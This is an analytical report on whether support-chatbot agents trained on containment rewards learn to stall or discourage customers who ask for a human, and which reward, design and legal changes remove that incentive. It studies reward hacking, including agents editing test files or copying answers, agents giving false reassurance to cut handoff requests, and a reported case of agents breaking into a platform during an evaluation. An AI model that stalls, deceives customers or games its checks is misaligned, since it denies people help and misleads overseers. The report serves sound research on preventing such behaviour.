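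In other respects, the comparison overstates the support for the hypothesis. The verifier accepted a copied hint every time, whereas stalling works only if the customer leaves, and it is sometimes recorded as a failure. The reward for stalling is therefore much noisier, and the agent needs more examples to learn from it. Both papers also trained their models to produce the wrong answers before reinforcement learning. A company wouldn't knowingly train its agent to stall, although its old transcripts might contain plenty of deflection.

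The user-feedback studies by Williams and colleagues (2024) and Liang and colleagues (2025) are closer to the support setting, because their models learned to mislead simulated users in conversation. Neither study offered the agent a handoff, and the models are old and small by current standards. Together with the verifier experiments, these studies make it plausible that training would find obstruction where the reward favours it, but we can only guess how quickly it would do so and how rare the behaviour could be at the start.

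### America Online's retention staff

In a well-documented human case from the early 2000s, customers who phoned the internet provider America Online (AOL) to cancel reached employees whose job was to change their minds and whose pay depended on customers staying. The New York Attorney General investigated, and the resulting 2005 settlement is an exhibit to AOL's *Petition to Reopen Proceedings and Modify Order* (2009).

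To earn a bonus, an employee had to "save" a minimum share of the customers who called to cancel. The minimum was 48 percent in 2002 and 49 percent from August 2004. A staff guide described a "Johnny Saver" who earned a $3,115 bonus in a month with 655 customers who hadn't cancelled within 24 hours and 320 who hadn't cancelled within 90 days. Employees below the minimum could also be sent for more training or lose their chance of promotion.

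The 24-hour count has the same weakness as an assumed resolution. If an employee recorded a save and left the account open, a customer who believed she had cancelled had no reason to call back the next day. She might not notice that the account was still open until her next bill.

AOL's own monitoring confirmed that some employees had failed to honour cancellations. According to Attorney General Eliot Spitzer, as reported in the *Los Angeles Times* article *AOL Case Points to a Trend* (2005), some who couldn't persuade a customer to stay didn't process the cancellation. The settlement concludes that certain practices "likely led to these problems" or created an atmosphere in which some staff mishandled calls. AOL paid $1.25 million without admitting a violation. It also agreed to stop making bonuses depend on a minimum rate and to have an independent party confirm that each saved customer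 wanted to stay.

The Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance*, a later settlement, records customers' allegations that AOL's staff misled them about the cancellation procedure, promised to cancel but did not, or transferred calls unnecessarily. AOL admitted no wrongdoing there either, and neither document records how common the conduct was.

A trained agent may be less likely than a person to discover obstruction, but could apply it more widely once it does. AOL's employees knew how their bonuses worked, so they could think of leaving an account open without first stumbling on it. An agent in training usually isn't told its reward and has to try something before the reward can reinforce it. Employees may refuse because they think it is wrong or fear losing their jobs, and the settlement refers only to "certain" staff failing to honour requests. An AI agent's conversations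 all run on the same policy, so if it learns to stall a particular kind of customer, every customer of that kind is at risk, even if the agent doesn't stall all of them.

The bonus also had a cut-off that the running example lacks. An employee at 47 percent gained a whole bonus by reaching 48, which made the last few saves of the month worth far more than the rest. The AOL case is therefore good evidence that rewarding an outcome instead of the customer's choice can lead to obstruction, but we can't use it to estimate how large a penalty would have the same effect on an AI system.

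### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have trained a support agent on containment and then measured whether it obstructs requests for a human. Companies may have run one privately. A public version could be run on tau-bench, which already has simulated customers, working tools and a way to transfer a conversation.

The experimenters would give the agent a mix of problems it can and can't solve. The simulated customers would ask for a person at a scripted point, so the agent couldn't change how many requests it received. Employees would always be free, so any claim that nobody was available would be false and easy to check.

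The training runs would vary the handoff penalty c, the recording probability q, and the chance g that a customer leaves after a delay. The predictions below apply the stalling condition from the previous analysis to unsolvable problems, with g = 0.2, r = 1, F = 4, credit for silent exits and a penalty of 0.05 per turn. Each figure is the average change in reward from one stalling turn.

| Handoff penalty c | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.8 |
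|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05 | −0.25 | −0.65 |
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| 3 | +0.65 | +0.35 | −0.05 |

If customers never leave, every figure becomes −0.05. At g = 0.05, only three of the nine figures are positive: c = 1 with q = 0.1, and c = 3 with q = 0.1 or 0.4. Testing all 27 combinations five times each would take 135 training runs, but a smaller experiment could compare just the corners of the table.

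Each trained agent should then face the same set of new customers. Otherwise, an agent trained with impatient customers would complete fewer handoffs partly because more of them left. Some of the test customers should never give up, so that their departure doesn't cut the delay short. The experimenters would measure:

- how many handoffs the agent completes per request
- how many turns pass between the request and the handoff
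- how often the agent makes a false statement about staff, waiting times or the state of the problem

They should take the same measurements before training to find out how often the starting model already stalls. Half of the runs could start from an ordinary model and half from one exposed to examples of stalling, which would show how much the result depends on the behaviour already being there. The counterfactual test, with c at zero and no credit for silent exits, would separate the effect of the reward from the general effect of training.

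If delays grew in the cells with positive figures and stayed flat in the others, that would be strong evidence that containment-weighted rewards teach obstruction. If delays grew in every cell, the cause would be something else, perhaps the simulator or the prompt. If an agent that had already seen examples of stalling still handed customers over promptly at c = 3, q = 0.1 and g = 0.2, that would cast serious doubt on the fourth premise, because few companies would create conditions that favour stalling more.

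## Which changes remove the incentive

A company can change its reward without waiting for that experiment. Obstruction requires all four premises, so a remedy works if it reliably makes one of them false. The hardest case is a customer whose problem the agent can't solve, at a company that records a tenth of its failures and counts all other silent exits as successes. In that case, the agent earns 0.5 for keeping her until she gives up and −1 for handing her off to a human.

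### Changing the numbers in the reward

The table shows what the agent earns in that case after various changes to the reward. Everything not listed stays as in the running example.

| Change | Handoff earns | Giving up earns | Does the agent gain by handing off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0.5 | No |
| c cut to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Silence scores 0 | −1 | −0.4 | No |
| Silence scores 0 and c cut to 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | Yes |
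| q raised to 0.4 | −1 | −1 | No difference |
| q raised to 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | Yes |
| F raised to 20 | −1 | −1.1 | Yes |
| Requested handoffs earn 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |

Scoring silence as zero and lowering the handoff penalty c below 0.4 together remove the incentive to obstruct. Neither change is enough alone. Setting c to zero was right when records were complete, but here a silent exit would still earn 0.5. If only the score for silence changes, obstructing earns −0.4, which is still better than the −1 for a handoff.

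Even with no handoff penalty and no credit for silence, the agent hands over only the customers it is least likely to help. If it has to choose once between handing over and keeping a customer, it keeps anyone it has more than a 29 percent chance of helping. Under the earlier assumptions about costs and harm, that threshold should be 80 percent.

A narrower rule would still give credit for silence in general, but not when the customer has asked for a person. Suppose silence after such a request scores −0.7. Giving up then earns 0.9 × (−0.7) − 0.1 × 4 = −1.03, slightly worse than the −1 for a handoff. An agent with a fix that works 80 percent of the time would still offer it. If half of the customers it helps confirm the solution, and the agent hands over the rest when the fix fails, the offer earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.08. Scoring silence after a request as a full failure, at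 −4, would lower this to −1.4, so the agent would hand over immediately instead of offering a fix that usually works.

Raising q makes the second premise false. In live service, a company that now records a tenth of its failures would have to follow up with a random third of its other silent customers, and get an answer from every one, to raise q to 0.4. Raising q is much easier in training with simulated customers, because the trainers set the problem and can check whether the agent solved it, as tau-bench does by inspecting the database. They can also check whether a customer who asked for a person got one, so they don't need to score silence as success.

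Raising F is a poor substitute. F would have to exceed 19, and even at F = 20, a customer would still be worth keeping if the company recorded only 5 percent of that customer's failures. GRPO's usual rescaling also cancels much of the effect of raising F.

### Paying for requested handoffs

The company could reward a requested handoff instead of penalizing it. In the unsolvable case, a reward of 0.5 makes the agent indifferent, and a higher reward makes a handoff the better choice.

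However, the agent then gains from requests it provokes. If the reward for granting a request is 1, getting a customer with an unsolvable problem to ask for a person gives the agent 0.5 more than letting her give up. The agent gains even when it could solve the problem 90 percent of the time, because keeping that customer yields an average of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is less than 1. It could provoke requests by giving unhelpful answers or by suggesting a person in every message.

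No flat reward for handing customers to a human avoids this. The reward that leaves the agent indifferent between handing off and keeping the customer is 0.5 for the unsolvable case, 0.95 for the 90 percent case, and −3 for an unsolvable case where the customer is likely to complain (q = 0.8). The company would have to estimate, when each customer asks for a human, how much reward the agent would have received for keeping her. Some formal models of interruption assume a designer can do this. Even with a perfect estimate, the agent would have no reason to mention that human staff exist. Small rewards for handing off could be useful once the company has fixed the credit for silence, but they are a bad replacement for fixing it.

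### Taking the decision away from the agent

The third premise fails if something other than the trained policy decides about handoffs. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes a separate model that Intercom built to make this decision for its support agent, Fin. Whenever a customer writes to Fin, the model uses the conversation and the business's escalation rules to decide whether to hand over immediately, offer a human, or let Fin answer. Most escalations now start with ordinary language rather than the "Talk to a person" button, so the model has to recognise requests in many wordings.

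Intercom first used a large language model to decide when to escalate, but it was slow and gave the team little control over how readily it escalated. The team then fine-tuned smaller language models on 100,000 examples labelled by the larger one and reached 97 percent accuracy. The final version uses ModernBERT, a model suited to classifying text, trained on 4 million examples. It also predicts the reason for an escalation and which of the business's rules apply. It made the right three-way decision in 97.4 percent of evaluation cases. In production it handles 90 percent of cases, with accuracy above 98 percent. A large language model handles the rest, which are mostly very long or complex.

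This training penalises the model for disagreeing with a label. The score doesn't depend on whether an employee joined the conversation, so the model has no incentive to obstruct. It can still miss requests, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of how often. If one message in ten called for a handoff, a model that missed a quarter of those and got everything else right would be 97.5 percent accurate. Yarullin writes that the model was especially good at spotting escalation requests, but gives no separate figure for them.

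A company could also reintroduce containment when it sets how confident the model must be before it escalates. If it chose the threshold with the highest resolution rate, it would be selecting for missed requests. Intercom reports that adjusting its thresholds reduced false negatives, presumably missed escalations, so it seems to have done the opposite.

The answering model still writes the messages that customers read before they decide whether to ask for a person. If its reward penalises handoffs, the false reassurance that cut requests from 60 to 20 percent still raises its average reward by 0.6, however good the separate model is. The company therefore has to change the answering model's reward as well. It could exclude conversations that end in a requested handoff from training, much as Microsoft excluded sessions without a survey reply. In the unsolvable case, the average reward in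 the remaining conversations is 0.5 after either the frank message or the reassurance, so lying doesn't raise it. But the answering model would then learn nothing from answers so bad that customers immediately asked for a person.

### Whether a higher resolution rate means better service

In a live A/B test, Intercom's separate model significantly raised the resolution rate, including confirmed resolutions, though Yarullin doesn't say by how much. It also made each escalation decision half a second faster and lowered the cost per resolution by about 3 percent.

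A higher resolution rate could mean that the old model had been escalating problems Fin could solve. It could also mean that the new model missed more requests for a human, since a conversation can still count as resolved when a request is missed. If 1,000 conversations included 100 requests, and the new model missed ten more of them than the old one, the rate would rise by half a percentage point if half of those customers left quietly.

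The rise in confirmed resolutions and the drop in false negatives support the better explanation. To confirm it, Intercom would need to report how many customers who asked for a person reached one, and how long that took. Those figures would be more informative than the resolution rate for judging any remedy of this kind, because an agent can't improve them by waiting for customers to leave.

### Rewarding accurate answers

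Another approach is to score what the agent writes and ignore how the conversation ends. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* does this for a company's referral programme. The reward for a written reply is

R = min(1, A × (0.3 + 0.7C) + B) × W.

A is the share of the reply's factual claims supported by evidence the agent looked up. C measures how much of what a human employee told the customer at that point is also in the reply. It counts only claims the researchers could verify and is adjusted for whether the reply meets the customer's intent. B is a small bonus for consulting the right sources, and W lowers the score for breaking rules, missing the customer's intent or writing too much.

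A reply with four supported claims that covers half of the employee's verified claims earns 0.65 before the bonus and any penalties. If one of the four claims is invented, the reply earns 0.49. A reply whose only claim is "The bank is already reversing the second charge" earns nothing if that claim is false. The customer's reaction isn't part of the formula.

The verification matters because employees often know things the agent can't check. Of 8,680 factual claims in past employee replies, the researchers' checking system could support 74.8 percent. When the researchers rewarded coverage alone, 76.7 percent of the agent's text answers contained unsupported claims or broke a rule. Rewarding precision alone cut this to 24.8 percent, but only 61.8 percent of outcomes addressed what the customer needed. The penalty for missing the customer's intent was part of a later change that raised this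 share from 60.5 to 70.5 percent.

That penalty matters most for requests for a human. If the judge treats "I want a person" as the customer's intent, a polite link to the help page loses reward. The main results don't separate out such requests, though, and one trend is a little worrying. On 500 conversations that a human employee had taken over after the old bot failed to handle them, training raised the share the agent answered in text from 72.3 to 88.9 percent and lowered the share of outcomes that met the customer's need from 89.0 to 71.5 percent. Handing off was one of the other options, and the reward includes checks against using it inappropriately, so some of the extra answers may have replaced handoffs that customers wanted. The agent also loses no reward for leaving the live chat team out of a list of options unless the employee had mentioned that team.

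In live use, the share of conversations closed without a human employee rose from 63.3 percent with the old bot to 80.8 percent with the new agent, and repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1 to 28.9 percent. The drop in repeat contacts could partly reflect customers giving up, but experts who read the conversations found at least one error in 9.3 percent of the new agent's, compared with 25.9 percent of the old bot's. Because the old bot was scripted, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

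The evidence suggests that a company can get much more containment without rewarding it. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.5, which the team hadn't trained, closed 85.2 percent of conversations without an employee, and the final trained agent closed 84.4 percent. If better answers alone produce gains this large, a handoff penalty can add less, and most of what it adds may come from customers who needed a person.

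### Giving the agent another way out

An agent with an unsolvable case might behave better if it had an approved way to report that it is stuck. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this on coding agents. Eight models from five families worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. An agent could reward hack, or earn a good score without doing the task, by copying the expected answers into its program or editing the test files.

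Some agents got a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, some got a written policy against cheating, and some got both. Each figure covers 360 attempts.

| What the agents had | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

Six of the eight models never cheated when they had both the tool and the policy, but Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more with either one alone than with neither. Agents with both solved about as many problems as agents with neither (52.5 and 50.6 percent), so they weren't using the tool as an excuse to give up.

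In both situations, the agent can't finish the task honestly but can still satisfy the metric. But Gomez didn't retrain the models, and they faced no penalty for reporting a fault. A support agent can usually hand the customer to a human already, but the reward penalizes handoffs. If a company added a "can't solve this" report that led to a handoff and still carried a penalty of 1, training would discourage the report just as it discourages the handoff. Even without the penalty, a report would earn 0, compared with 0.5 for a silent exit. The result therefore supports adding a reporting tool together with a clear written rule, but it is no evidence that agents would keep using the tool after training on a bad reward.

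Gomez also describes a change to training that OpenAI proposed after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation that contained impossible tasks. Graders would reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. A support company could similarly reward a handoff when the case was beyond the agent. This avoids the main problem with a flat reward, because provoking a request in a solvable case would bring no extra reward. *RL-ADA* already works roughly this way.

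### Billing rules that exempt handoffs

Billing rules can influence which reward a vendor chooses. In chats, Intercom doesn't charge businesses when Fin escalates because a customer asked for a person or showed frustration. For phone calls, it charges $1.99 per outcome and nothing if the caller asks for a person or hangs up during the transfer. The phone rule lacks the chat rule's exception for customers who stop replying while Fin collects details. Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human employee finishes, according to a summary in the trade outlet PYMNTS, which is less authoritative than Zendesk's own terms.

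These exemptions protect the business from paying for an agent's failures, but they cost the vendor its $0.99 fee when a chat customer asks for a person. A vendor that copied its price list into the reward would set r at 1 and both c and F at 0, since a recorded failure only cancels the fee. At q = 0.1, the agent would then earn 0.9 if the customer left and 0 for a handoff.

Intercom charges the same $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that a business has set up to end in a handoff as when Fin resolves the customer's problem. If Intercom instead charged a flat fee for every conversation, it would earn as much from any other handoff as from a resolution, but businesses would also pay for conversations in which Fin achieved nothing.

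### What California requires and New York City proposes

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as National Law Review's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* notes. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses that have more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide and serve customers with a California account address. During business hours, these businesses must give customers a simple way to request a human employee on every platform where they provide customer service. A commonly understood command, a menu choice or a spoken request is enough.

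When a customer asks for a human, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect her within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once she reaches an employee, the business must try to keep each wait to 15 minutes and the total to one hour. It may not present a chatbot as a human.

The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Businesses aren't liable for emergencies, outages or other unforeseen circumstances beyond their control. The law also exempts hospitals in most of their dealings with patients, some regulated telephone and water services, lines reserved for other businesses, and consumer reporting agencies. Because of that last exemption, the law probably doesn't protect people like the CFPB's complainant with the frozen credit report.

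The civil penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law directly, but according to National Law Review, customers may try to sue under California's general unfair competition law.

The time limit starts when the customer asks for a human, so the law doesn't cover an agent that talks her out of asking. An agent can also stall after she asks. If it delays customers once a minute and each delay drives away 20 percent of those remaining, only about 4 percent are left after 15 minutes. At the rate Castellanos and colleagues estimated for a telecommunications company, about 83 percent would remain. The statute has no rule for counting customers who leave before the time is up, though a prosecutor could argue that deliberate stalling isn't a good-faith effort.

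New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed stricter rules on 20 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*, they would also cover telephone menus and chatbots that follow fixed rules. A business would have to let customers transfer in a single step, such as a button or voice command. If nobody was available or the queue was unreasonably long, it would have to tell them how else to get human help. According to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026), customers wouldn't have to go through further automated steps or justify the request. This would prohibit much of what this report counts as stalling, including questions an agent asks before it will transfer anyone.

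Civil penalties would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 after that, plus compensation for customers. The rules would not cover airlines or national banks, so the customer with the double charge might not benefit if she complained to her bank.

The rules were still a proposal on 26 November 2026, when WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) appeared. National Law Review dated the public hearing 19 November, but Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) dated it 18 December.

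### When a fine changes the agent's behavior

Suppose each obstructed request saves a company $5 of an employee's time. A $5,000 fine makes obstruction unprofitable if the authorities detect and punish more than one case in 1,000. With New York's first penalty of $525, the threshold is about one in 105. These thresholds are low, but they apply only if every obstructed customer counts as a separate violation, and California's statute doesn't define what one violation is. If a prosecutor treated a policy that obstructed 10,000 customers as a single first violation, the company would save $50,000 and pay at most $5,000.

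Obstruction is difficult to detect because the customers who give up are the least likely to report it. An early version of California's bill would have required businesses to run a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach a person, but legislators later removed that requirement (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that it was unclear how the Attorney General would measure or audit a good-faith effort (CalChamber, 2026). The final law accepts "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so a company with a working transfer button might pass even if its agent discouraged customers from using it.

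New York's proposal would help detect obstruction by requiring businesses to keep records of conversations for at least three years, but someone would still have to read them. In March 2026, an official told the City Council that the department needed six months to turn a complaint into an investigation (Streetsblog New York City, *Mamdani's Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch*, 2026). WilmerHale writes that the mayor has since expanded the department's budget and staff.

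Detection also isn't enough by itself, because the fine isn't part of the reward used in training. If one unit of reward represents $5, the agent gains 1.5 units, or $7.50, by keeping the customer in the unsolvable case. Suppose the authorities catch one case in 1,000, and the company subtracts the average fine of $5 per case from the reward for obstruction. The company now breaks even on obstruction, but the agent earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 by keeping the customer, which is still better than the −1 it earns otherwise. Deterring the agent takes a larger penalty than deterring the company because the agent's reward also overstates the benefit of the customer leaving.

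The company would have to deduct that average for every obstructed request in training. If it instead deducted 1,000 units in the one conversation in 1,000 that led to a fine, most training batches would contain no fine, and when a fine did appear, GRPO's rescaling would shrink the deduction.

A fine is more likely to work if it leads a company to choose a different reward or to transfer customers automatically. In California, the business that serves the customer pays the penalties, but a vendor such as Intercom may have trained the agent. The business then has to press the vendor for a better reward or switch vendors. National Law Review advises companies to review their agreements with chatbot developers, and those agreements could require the vendor to disclose whether it penalises handoffs.

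### The cost of needless handoffs

A remedy can also go too far and lead agents to hand over customers they could have helped. Everyone who needs an employee then waits longer, and the wait can grow very quickly. Suppose one employee can handle an average of ten customers an hour and eight arrive. With random arrivals and varied problems, the standard formula for a simple queue gives an average wait of 24 minutes. One more customer an hour, perhaps with a problem the agent could have fixed in two minutes, raises the average wait to 54 minutes.

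The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an earlier version of AB 1609, which had a five-minute limit, as too rigid. CalChamber asked legislators to let automated systems address a customer's concern before a human has to step in. According to National Law Review, Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, objects to New York's proposal because he doubts that human representatives will solve problems if they must follow scripts or lack authority. He also warns that compliance costs may raise prices. If he is right about the scripts, a customer who is guaranteed a transfer could wait longer and still have the double charge unresolved.

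These are good reasons to limit needless handoffs, but not to hide the option to reach a person, since the agent can still offer a fix while the customer waits. California's law allows a business to book an appointment when nobody is free, which spreads the work over quieter hours. The company can also hire more people. In the queue above, a second employee would cut the average wait to about a minute and a half.

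A handoff penalty could also be appropriate when employees are very busy. If a long queue raises the cost of an employee's time to 3, the right penalty under the earlier assumptions is 2. But if silent exits earn credit, an agent facing that penalty hands over a customer it can't help only if the company records more than 60 percent of failures. The busier employees are, the larger the share of failures the company must record before it can safely penalize handoffs.
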